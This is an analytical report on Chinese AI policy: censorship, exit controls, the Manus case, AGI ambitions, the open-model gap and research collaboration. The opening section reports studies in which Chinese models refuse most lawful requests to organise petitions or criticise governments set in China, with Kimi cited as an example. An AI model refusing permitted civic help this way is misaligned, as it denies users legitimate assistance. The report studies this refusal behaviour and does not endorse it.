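In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals follow the party's political concerns or only reflect general caution. Their main comparison covered four Chinese and four American models. The researchers asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition. They wrote each request in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that the models refused.

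| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

Chinese models also refused requests to help people organise more often than requests to help them express an opinion, whether for or against a government. They refused 24 per cent of requests to express support for a government and 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of it. This resembles older findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might lead people to act together. The models were stricter than those censors, refusing 42 per cent of requests that only criticised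 a government. They usually distinguished criticism from mobilisation correctly when the researchers asked them to classify the requests, so misclassification does not explain the refusals. A company has reason to be stricter than the state if it faces punishment for one bad answer but little for an unnecessary refusal.

The experiment does not establish that the rules caused these differences. American models also refused more often when the setting was China, though they refused far less overall. In a separate test with harmful requests, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for political subjects than for others, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. When the questions were in Chinese, the effect of a Chinese setting was much smaller, partly because models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing outright.

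Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of regulation from other causes of censorship. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time and the others less than 3 per cent. One Chinese model wrongly described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. ChatGLM refused least often of the four Chinese models and was the only one of them released before the rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation having increased censorship, but ChatGLM came out of academic research, which may also explain the difference.

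Training data matter too. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. A model can therefore absorb official language even if its developer does not answer to a Chinese regulator. But Pan and Xu found that switching the language between Chinese and English made much less difference than switching between Chinese and foreign models, so training data are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

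The content rules cover products more than research. They exempt universities, institutes and companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A scientist can study how models reason, or how to train them more cheaply, without the models having to pass the political test. A model does have to pass if it becomes a public chatbot.

### Why public debate about AI is quiet

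Chinese people seem much keener on AI than Americans are. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 per cent of respondents in China thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. Wang argues that outsiders should not take such figures at face value, because the authorities suppress many of the arguments that might change people's minds. Censors have removed articles that called for access to foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

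Wang's clearest example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University. In 2019 she criticised the use of facial recognition in Beijing's subway, and she later warned that a proposed national internet identity system would greatly extend state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her. A junior researcher would have less protection than Lao, who had a prestigious post and expert knowledge.

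Some criticism is still possible. People complain online about scams and losing their jobs to AI, and the public widely discussed a court ruling that a company could not dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken over the job. The government also restricts products it considers harmful, such as chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent. But independent unions, digital rights groups and campaigning lawyers, who might turn complaints into pressure on the government, can barely operate. Surveillance makes it harder still to organise against surveillance, because campaigners have to find one another and meet without being detected.

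Company founders are careful as well. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews. Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, always says he builds humanoid robots because it makes money. American executives publish essays about the future of civilisation, but their Chinese counterparts remember that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, vanished from public view after criticising financial regulators.

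Censorship makes the survey hard to interpret, but it does not prove that Chinese enthusiasm is false. People in India and other emerging economies with freer debate also tend to be more optimistic about AI than Americans are. Wang gives stronger evidence that opponents cannot organise than of how many there are.

How much the limits on debate affect researchers depends on their field. Someone who designs chips or proves theorems may hardly notice them. In the social sciences, limiting speech comes close to choosing the topic, because a scholar who cannot publish criticism of police surveillance has little reason to study it. AI safety is a mixed case. Chinese scientists publish on how to keep advanced systems under human control, but Wang notes that for the government, "AI safety" also includes the security of the regime.

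### Who may leave the country

The Chinese authorities have long held the passports of some academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies. Similar limits have recently reached private AI companies. In March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's reasoning model made it famous, the press reported that some of the company's employees had to hand in their passports. In May 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that people doing "advanced AI work" at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. The requirement applied to founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear whether it depended on seniority or on the kind of work. In September, the press reported that the authorities had extended the restrictions to some families.

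These accounts rest on anonymous sources, not a published order. They are plausible because they are consistent with one another and with older practice in the public sector. But outsiders cannot tell how many people need approval, how often officials refuse it, or whether someone can appeal a refusal.

The State Council, China's cabinet, published exit rules in July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) sets out the main provisions. Officials may stop citizens from leaving if they consider them a danger to China's "industrial or technological security", or if the citizens have broken the regulations on importing and exporting technology. People who engage in illegal activities abroad may have to stay in China for six months to three years after they return.

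An engineer who took restricted technology to a foreign employer would presumably fall under these rules. It is much less clear whether someone who described an unpublished method to colleagues at a conference would. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that outsiders would learn how the rules worked only from cases. The published rules concern Chinese citizens, but Chong added that China has also imposed exit bans on foreigners.

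Travel bans may not be the best tool even for keeping tacit knowledge in the country. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, said of efforts to keep talent that "carrots are more important than sticks."

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The company began in China but had its headquarters in Singapore when Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought it for $2 billion. The Chinese government investigated the deal anyway and barred Manus executives, including its co-founders, from leaving China in the meantime. In April 2026 it blocked the deal on national security grounds and demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

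The co-founders' presence in China gave Beijing an obvious hold over the company, even though its headquarters were elsewhere. Meta also had its own reason to avoid a quarrel, since it earns a great deal from Chinese advertisers. It is hard to tell which pressure mattered more, but the case shows that Beijing can still put pressure on a company that has moved its head office abroad if its key people can be stopped at the border.

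Democracies block foreign takeovers too. In May 2026 the Dutch government stopped the American company Kyndryl from buying the IT supplier Solvinity. But democratic governments do not normally prevent a company's founders from leaving the country while they review a sale, and the founders can usually challenge the government's decision in an independent court.

The Manus case is better evidence that the Chinese state can deny technology to foreigners than that it can direct research. Beijing prevented American ownership of the company, but that does not mean officials took over its software or told its engineers what to build. The case does make it more believable that they could do so if they thought a system important enough.

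### Where the state's control is weaker

Manus is also evidence against the idea that the party supervises everything. If its managers had needed approval for every important decision, the company could hardly have moved its headquarters to Singapore and sold itself to Meta. Officials intervened after the sale, once they saw what they could lose.

Private laboratories have considerable freedom over their research because they do not depend on government grants. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early work. Private companies need models that customers will choose over their competitors', and five-year plans offer little guidance on how to train them. Since companies build most of the strongest Chinese models, this freedom covers much of the most important work. Officials can still influence that work through subsidies, licences and access to computing power, but these give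 them less control than choosing the experiments themselves would.

Companies differ even in how they treat politically sensitive subjects. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts based on 50 harmless political statements and 50 factually grounded statements critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts that conveyed the claim for 96 per cent of the harmless prompts and 18 per cent of the critical ones. For GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the figures were 99 and 92 per cent. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from 88 to 24 per cent, partly because the company's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts before the model could answer. All the prompts were in English, and a product for the Chinese public might behave differently. Still, differences this large between companies are hard to explain if they all follow the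 same detailed instructions.

Open releases also weaken state control, because people who download a Chinese model and run it on their own computers avoid the filters that the company puts around its public service. They may not escape the censorship built into the model itself. Laboratories release their models by choice, and the government could stop these releases by treating the most capable models as controlled technology.

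The state is also divided. The science ministry and the internet regulator have different jobs, and officials who want a successful AI industry may dislike rules that censors consider essential. Provinces and cities compete for companies with money, land and computing power. Xi Jinping complained about the result in July 2025, when he asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. His complaint suggests that central planners do not firmly control AI investment. A company can use this rivalry to get better terms, or move to a city whose officials interfere less. But a laboratory has more choice over its funding and location than over whether to hand over its results, because cities do not compete to protect companies from the security services.

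A private laboratory's freedom may also shrink as its work becomes more valuable. DeepSeek attracted little official attention while it was an obscure offshoot of a hedge fund. The reports about passports followed its success, and the reported travel approvals apply to people whose work the government considers strategically important. Researchers who join a small Chinese company for the freedom it gives them therefore cannot assume they will keep that freedom if they succeed.

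## Whether Beijing is trying to build artificial general intelligence

How tightly the party-state controls AI companies will depend partly on what it thinks they are about to build. If Chinese leaders want AGI and believe it is close, they have good reason to take charge of the work, and people who fear a permanent one-party state have more reason to worry. Official documents are a poor guide to what the leaders want, because the Chinese term for AGI also has a much less ambitious meaning.

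### One sentence, two translations

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, sets national policy until 2030. One sentence encourages innovation in several kinds of AI and ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, translates this phrase as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" and treats it as a commitment to build AGI. A commenter replied that the term had appeared in Chinese plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was a better translation. The poster later argued that a five-year plan matters more than earlier documents because it affects which provincial leaders get promoted.

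The sentence is ambiguous because of the adjective 通用, which means "general" in the sense of "for general use". Pei Wang put it in front of the ordinary Chinese term for AI to translate Goertzel's "AGI". But officials also write of 通用大模型, large models that do many jobs rather than serve a single industry. The sentence could therefore mean that Beijing is looking for a route to AGI, or that it wants better versions of the chatbots and agents that Chinese companies already sell.

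Specialists disagree too, even within Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who work there, told Kuo that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Yet a translator's note in CSET's English version of Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, says that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition. For a fuller discussion, the note refers readers to a 2022 CSET study by Hannas, Chang and two colleagues, which rejected "AGI" as too ambiguous to use.

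Context sometimes makes the right translation clear. In 2023 the government of Anhui province co-hosted a national competition for applications of 通用人工智能, with more than 300 teams and subsidies for winners who set up locally. The term must mean "general-purpose AI" there, because nobody expected the teams to have AGI. The sentence in the Five-Year Plan has no such context. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's close reading of the document, translates the term as "AGI" but warns that it may not carry the same connotations as in English.

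### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a state-backed institute whose aim is hard to mistranslate. It opened in 2020 with the support of the city's party committee and government, and Song-Chun Zhu became its director. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, lists the science and education ministries as joint backers and Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners.

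According to Yuan, Zhu says that a general AI must be able to complete an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions from its own values instead of only reacting to data, which rules out an ordinary chatbot. A household robot would show the second ability if it saw a spilled drink and fetched a cloth without being told. Zhu has also introduced the Tong Test to measure progress toward this goal. It borrows from the tests that psychologists use on infants and assesses a system's values as well as its abilities. What Zhu describes is much closer to AGI than to "general purpose AI," the term CSET's translator chose for this article.

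BIGAI's motto is "small data, big tasks". Its researchers want a system that learns by acting in a real or simulated environment, and so needs far fewer examples than a large language model. They draw on brain science to design it. In its profile of the institute, CSET found that BIGAI had recruited about 30 top scientists educated at leading American and British universities, several of them under US government programmes.

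Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. This shows how he presented AGI to the leadership, but a director who needs money has a strong reason to make such comparisons. The state funded an institute, though its core of 30 scientists is tiny compared with the weapons programme's workforce.

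Zhu made the case to a wider audience on 11 January 2025, at a forum at Peking University. He argued that Americans promote a story in which data, computing power and chips are barriers that no other country can overcome. In his view, this story discourages investors elsewhere and draws their money to the United States. He said China could seize the initiative in general AI.

Zhu's remarks may not reflect the government's view, although he sits on a national political advisory body and a website run by a state news agency published them. Much of what he said was a complaint. He thought Chinese companies had wasted resources in 2023 by rushing out imitations of Western models, and that the country urgently needed to change how it evaluates and rewards research. These complaints suggest that his programme did not yet have the state's full support. Nine days later DeepSeek released its reasoning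 model R1, which supported his claim that Chinese developers could get round a shortage of chips. But R1 was a large language model, the approach he wanted them to stop copying.

### The experiments in Wuhan

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) gives the most detailed account of AGI research outside Beijing. It describes two projects in the same high-tech zone. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone's managers announced a general AI platform for local industry and science. Its main model, Zidong Taichu, runs at a computing centre whose capacity grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second).

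If the centre uses the usual AI measure, 400 petaflops is about the capacity of 400 Nvidia H100 chips. At about the same time, the American company xAI was starting up a cluster of 100,000 such chips. Wuhan has other computing centres and expected a total of 30,000 petaflops in 2025, but many users share that capacity. Nobody could have trained a leading language model at the AI centre alone, though Zhu would reply that his approach should not need that much computing power.

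The partners said they were aiming for 自主可控 AGI, which the CSET study translates as "autonomously controllable". This phrase can also mislead, because in Chinese policy it usually describes technology that foreigners cannot cut off. It implies independence from American suppliers, but little about whether a powerful AI would stay under human control.

The other project belongs to a Peking University institute that opened in Wuhan in 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of artificial people that uses data about real individuals, groups and public services. Officials could test a decision on the simulated population before imposing it on the real one. Zhu has said the simulator could also give early warning of problems and monitor movements of people. The developers hope that an AI helping to run a city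 will learn from the inhabitants, become more intelligent and run the city better, until it develops into AGI.

Hannas and colleagues conclude that Wuhan is a test for the whole country, and that China and the United States are in a race to AGI. They also note that China's main science foundation asked for this kind of simulation in its 2025 guide to AGI research. Their evidence shows that state-funded scientists are pursuing AGI and that the state knows it. But much of it comes from the institutes' websites, speeches and local newspapers, where people can make ambitious claims without having to prove them. The evidence does not show that the simulator is becoming more intelligent, though a simulator that helps officials watch a population could be dangerous even if its intelligence never improves.

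CSET's 2022 study was broader, tracking machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces as possible routes to general AI. Looking beyond language models reduces the chance of missing an unexpected breakthrough, but it also makes the Chinese effort look larger by including work that may have other goals. The new Five-Year Plan, for instance, presents brain-computer interfaces mainly as a way to diagnose brain disease and help patients move again.

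### What national policy asks for

The Jamestown Foundation article makes the fullest argument that these local projects belong to a national strategy. In 2023 the city of Beijing promised to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore new paths to AGI. Shanghai followed with its own AGI programme in April 2025. That month Xi Jinping urged the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to "win the advantage" in AI, and in August the government published its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. The article argues that advanced research and everyday use support each other, so a policy focused on factories and hospitals does not prove that the government has no interest in AGI.

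That argument is sound, but the article has less evidence about the central government than about the cities. It says that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech that it treats as a blueprint. It cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry as a sign that AGI had entered industrial policy, but the official summary it quotes was about general large models and their use in manufacturing. It quotes the words 通用人工智能 from the government's 2017 AI plan but later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 avoided them.

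The Five-Year Plan is a better guide to Beijing's priorities, because it covers both AGI and things that Beijing certainly wants. It calls for "decisive breakthroughs" and "extraordinary measures" on chips and other technologies that China still has to import, according to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) also links the "extraordinary measures" to leadership in AI. But the plan calls only for exploring AGI. Trivium China thinks Beijing may doubt that ever larger models are the only way to reach AGI, or may not want to base national strategy on a disputed idea.

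The AI provisions in the 15th Five-Year Plan mostly concern the technology's use. The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of advanced science, but *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that the new one focuses on applying it, and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* reaches the same conclusion. The government is also adding AI-powered devices to its subsidies for shoppers, and the head of the state planning agency expects AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030.

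Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese policymakers care less about building artificial general intelligence than about making models efficient, getting people to use them, and putting AI into physical machines. He made the same case to the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2026, and partly attributed these priorities to Chinese companies' limited access to computing power and capital. If shortages are the main reason, Beijing's priorities could change once Chinese factories make enough good chips. An essay in *American Affairs* warns against assuming that China has settled for second best, because its leaders may sincerely believe that widespread use matters more.

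Chinese officials also want AI that they can control. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes them as intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Goertzel gave a similar explanation in an online discussion among AGI enthusiasts around the start of 2021. He wrote that AGI frightened the Chinese government because it valued stability above all and knew that such a system would be hard to control. He thought it preferred narrow tools, each with a definite purpose.

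Goertzel had lived in Hong Kong for nine years by then. He had met the AGI teams at Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba and leading professors at Tsinghua, Fudan and Peking universities, and he said he had looked "moderately hard" for an urgent push towards AGI without finding one. He did not believe there was a large secret project either, because hiring in China did not fit the pattern of one. In 2009, by contrast, he had thought that foreign experts might help China reach AGI first.

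His report is good evidence about 2020 but much weaker about the present. As he pointed out, China had no equivalent of DeepMind or OpenAI at the time. BIGAI was a few months old and still advertising for staff, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot existed. Chinese officials may still dislike the idea of a machine they cannot control, but Chinese companies have since shown that they can build very capable systems that their owners can control most of the time.

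### What the companies want

DeepSeek describes itself as "dedicated to making AGI a reality". In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has also spoken of AGI as the company's purpose. These companies use the English abbreviation themselves, so translation is not an issue, and they mean much the same by it as their American competitors do.

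Such statements also help companies recruit staff and attract investors, so they may exaggerate how much of the work is about AGI. DeepSeek, which is backed by a hedge fund, had less need to impress investors, so its stated aim is more convincing than most. But that aim is evidence only of the company's own goals, and Hannas and colleagues are too quick to describe AGI as a goal it shares with the national government.

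China could get AGI even if its government never set out to build it. The United States came to lead the field mainly because private companies wanted to build powerful AI and investors paid for it. Beijing could leave AGI research to Chinese companies, keep subsidising useful products, and step in once a company had something worth taking over. This would suit a government that is unsure whether AGI is possible, since others would bear most of the cost of finding out. For someone deciding whether to join DeepSeek or Moonshot, the company's ambition therefore matters more than the wording of a five-year plan.

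### How far behind Chinese models are

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best American model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. The first publicly available proprietary model to score at least 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days earlier.

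The lag was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the model's weights, the numbers a user needs to run it. Over the next 29 days it grew to 93 days because no stronger open model appeared. A lag measured this way rises steadily until a better open model comes out, then drops, so a single reading can mislead.

Other researchers have compared open-weight models with closed ones by different methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

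| Source | Basis of comparison | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Combined score, average since January 2026 | about 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

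The private tests probably show the larger gap because developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3 per cent. That gap may be larger than it sounds, because a few per cent on a difficult test can take months to gain.

These figures only approximate the gap between the two countries. The comparisons of open models leave out closed Chinese models, and companies in both countries may have stronger models they have not released. Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leader, so China is ahead by about three months among models that anyone can download.

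The gap of three or four months is weak evidence of what Beijing wants, because it could result either from a state racing for AGI without enough chips or from private companies competing only for customers.

### What a state AGI project would look like

A government trying to build AGI as fast as possible would probably gather scarce chips in one place, move the best researchers there and stop sharing their findings with foreigners, all of which would leave traces. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

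Chinese AI researchers still publish their work. They were the largest group at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and Moonshot published the weights of the country's leading open model last month. In March 2026 Premier Li Qiang praised Chinese open-source models and promised to support their developers. The government could still be hiding something better, but it would be odd for it to encourage companies to give away work that a secret project needed.

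China's AI specialists are still spread among companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which compete for staff, and the state's openly declared AGI institutes are small. The exit controls of 2026 make it harder for specialists to leave the country but don't bring them together. The Five-Year Plan also says that leading companies should have more freedom to choose their technical approach in national research projects, which a government running a crash programme would be unlikely to allow.

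Computing power is the most useful thing to watch, because a very large data centre needs buildings, electricity and chips that are difficult to hide. China's public computing network has eight national hubs, and many companies run their own data centres. A moderately sized secret project could exist within this system, but one as large as those of the leading American companies would be much harder to conceal.

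One early sign of concentration in the plan is its call for feasibility studies on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters for AI. If the government builds one and rents it out to hospitals, car makers and competing AI companies, that would fit its policy of spreading AI through the economy. The case that Beijing is racing for AGI would no longer depend on the translation of 通用 if the government instead reserved the cluster for a single laboratory and started moving the best engineers there.

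## What China gains from foreign collaboration that it would not have anyway

A Chinese laboratory publishes a paper with a professor in Toronto. If it would have reached the same result alone six months later, the professor has saved it six months, however important the paper is. This is its counterfactual gain, meaning what it gets from the collaboration beyond what it would have had without it:

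counterfactual gain = position with the partner − position without the partner

Much of the dispute over research ties is about what China would have without them. Critics of collaboration usually count papers, grants and visits, which show only what China receives through those ties. Most academic AI research is public, so a ban on co-authorship would deny China only the knowledge that papers leave out and any papers that nobody would have written without the partnership.

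China's gain also depends on how many foreign researchers refuse to work with it. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 but only slightly more than a quarter in a recent count in The Strategist, so most of China's foreign partners are already outside the United States. A Chinese group that loses one professor can usually find another. Replacements would be much harder to find if all the democracies refused together, and a government can reasonably worry about the total amount of collaboration even though no individual professor affects it much.

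### What can pass between partners

A collaboration can carry six things, and China can get some of them easily without a partner.

| What passes | How much China can get without the partner |
|---|---|
| Published results | Nearly all, though sometimes later |
| Tacit knowledge | Some, by hiring people or by trial and error |
| Trained people | Most, since Chinese universities now train large numbers |
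| Data | All of it if the partners release it, otherwise perhaps none |
| Computing power | Less than it wants, because of export controls |
| Prestige | A good deal, from its own results |

In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used citations to trace how knowledge moves between the two countries. They found that Chinese AI patents rely heavily on the most advanced American technology, while American patents rely much less on Chinese work. But Chinese inventors can cite published American work without collaborating with Americans, so this finding is not evidence that China depends on American collaborators.

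Tacit knowledge is harder to acquire from a distance. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence of "learning by hiring", in which companies gain know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that have more of it. MERICS warns that joint research can also transfer know-how.

Papers written with foreign researchers are a small part of what Chinese scientists produce. Those with European co-authors made up about 8 per cent of China's English-language AI papers in 2021, according to MERICS, and roughly 80 per cent of all AI papers by Chinese authors in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals.

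### A joint project on bridges

Suppose a group in Toronto and another at Zhejiang University train a model to find bridge cracks in drone video. The Canadians have a large set of labelled pictures and a small computing cluster. A doctoral student from Zhejiang spends a year with the Toronto group.

The partners publish their paper and code, so any engineer in China can use both. Engineers there could have done the same if Toronto had worked without Zhejiang, though Toronto might have finished some months later. China's only gain from the published result is getting it those months earlier, as every other country does.

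The student learns things that are not in the paper, such as which labels were wrong, why the first two training runs failed, and how an experienced supervisor decides to drop an idea. That knowledge would also help someone build a drone that detects vehicles. But a student who came to Toronto for an ordinary doctorate would learn the same things without a joint project.

If the Canadians publish the pictures, the collaboration gives Zhejiang no special access to them. If they share the pictures privately, Zhejiang saves the cost of photographing and labelling some of the many bridges in China. Computing power could matter more. A student who keeps a login after going home has remote access to chips that are scarce in China, though a university cluster is tiny compared with what a company needs to train a leading model. A Toronto co-author's prestige may help the student find a job, but it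 does little for a university as well known as Zhejiang.

Most of what China gains that it would not have anyway therefore comes from the student's year abroad and possibly from the login. A rule barring Zhejiang as a named partner would stop the paper but might not affect the year abroad or the login. Closing the account when the student leaves would end the login access without harming the research.

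### Where Microsoft's Beijing researchers went

Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, is the best evidence that foreign institutions can change what China can do. It had more than 5,000 former staff by 2023, according to MacroPolo's *The Chinese Talent Behind Your Favorite Generative AI Product* (2023). Jingdong Wang spent 14 years there before becoming chief scientist at the search company Baidu, and Weiying Ma spent 15 before becoming a vice president of ByteDance's AI laboratory. A profile in a Chinese magazine (Wang, 2016) counted more than 500 former employees at big companies in China's IT industry. People still leave Microsoft for Chinese institutions. Li Hongzhi, who had led a generative AI group at Microsoft, recently became a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, Shi reported in the South China Morning Post.

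The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, concludes that Microsoft trained a generation of Chinese AI experts and strengthened China's military and surveillance state. A list of alumni is not enough to show this, because Microsoft's laboratory was next to Tsinghua and could recruit some of the country's best graduates, many of whom would have had distinguished careers anyway. Some would have left China. According to MacroPolo's *The Talent*, nearly half of the laboratory's 2009 and 2010 fellows with Chinese doctorates left for at least part of their careers.

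In *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), Matt Sheehan, then at the think tank MacroPolo, tried to work out the counterfactual for ResNet, the 2015 method for training deeper neural networks. He followed the careers of the four researchers who developed it at Microsoft. All four had studied at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and all later left the company. Kaiming He joined Facebook in California. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun went to Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company that the US government later sanctioned over surveillance in Xinjiang. Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a self-driving technology company in Beijing.

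Megvii could have used ResNet without hiring anyone, because the Microsoft team put the paper online as soon as it won a major image recognition contest. By hiring two of its members, Megvii gained people who could produce the next advance. Microsoft's lead from the method was probably short, since competitors adopted it quickly, but the success helped Microsoft recruit.

Sheehan thinks Chinese AI would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never opened the laboratory in 1998. The effects of closing it in 2012 are much harder to predict. Kaiming He and Jian Sun, who were already working together, might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, and Sun might have stayed with American companies. They might also have gone to Baidu, which opened a deep learning institute in 2013, or to a military laboratory that would have kept the method secret.

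Patent data from almost the whole world support the claim about 1998. *Innovation catalysts* (Crescenzi, Dyèvre and Neffke, 2020) compared regions where foreign companies began doing research with similar regions where they did not. The foreign research raised a region by 14 percentiles in the world innovation rankings within five years. This is an average over nearly four decades, and it applies more to places that are starting out than to Beijing in 2026, which has little room left to climb.

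### Why walls around an open laboratory leak

When Google announced its Beijing centre, the newsletter writer Bill Bishop asked how the company would keep its research out of China's security apparatus. Sheehan answered in MacroPolo's *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018) that Google could refuse to sell products to the police, but any wall around its basic research would be "permeable".

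Foreign research reaches China partly because researchers change jobs. An engineer who has solved a fundamental problem can apply the core of the solution to new data at another company without stealing files. The founders of four leading Chinese facial recognition companies, SenseTime, Megvii, DeepGlint and Yitu, all had research experience at American laboratories or at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Research also spreads through publication. Sheehan wrote that a breakthrough in Berkeley would almost certainly end up strengthening some part of the surveillance system in Beijing.

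This argument undermines both Google's assurances and the case for closing the centre. If results from Berkeley reach the Chinese police anyway, moving a laboratory from Beijing to California stops the local hiring and training but not the spread of its papers. Sheehan also thought Chinese experts already had the tools to build a comprehensive surveillance state, whatever Google did.

The argument applies less well to today's most advanced commercial models, because companies such as OpenAI no longer publish all their methods. Someone who has worked at such a company knows unpublished methods that an academic who works only on open research usually doesn't.

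### Whether hiring from America still helps

Chinese companies seem to benefit less than they once did from recruiting from American ones. In *Sputnik Moments*, Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2025) used online career profiles to find about 22,000 people who had moved from large, innovative American companies to Chinese organisations. They matched these moves with patents in technologies that the Pentagon considers critical, including AI, and identified breakthroughs using a measure based on the patents' text.

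Between 2008 and 2013, Chinese organisations that received more of these researchers later produced noticeably more breakthrough patents. After 2013 the association fell sharply. People who had worked at the American companies appeared on only 1.4 per cent of breakthrough patents, almost exactly the same share as for other patents. The economists also found very weak effects on the newcomers' colleagues, who would be expected to pick up any tacit knowledge they brought. They conclude that the movement of corporate researchers is not a major way for knowledge to reach China.

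The early association may exaggerate the newcomers' contribution, because companies that recruit abroad often invest in other ways too. The later figures could exclude people China has hidden. The economists mention reports that experts in light-source technology, which is used to make chips, filed patents under aliases. They found online profiles for inventors on only 77 per cent of breakthrough AI patents. Patents are also a poor record of how to train a language model, since companies can keep that knowledge secret.

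*Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, used a broader test and found that fewer than one in ten Chinese patents in critical technologies involved an inventor with any American experience or training. Fortune (2026) took this as evidence against the belief that Beijing relies on returning talent. It is good evidence that most Chinese inventors did not train or work in America, but a few returning scientists could still have a disproportionate effect, for example by training others.

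### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, identified 223 researchers who co-wrote the first five papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek and looked up their careers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. OpenAlex had records of where 201 of them had worked or studied.

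Of those 201 authors, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for one year and nine for five years or more. The group with American experience had a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for all the authors. A June 2026 update by the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Most of the 80 with American experience were now in China.

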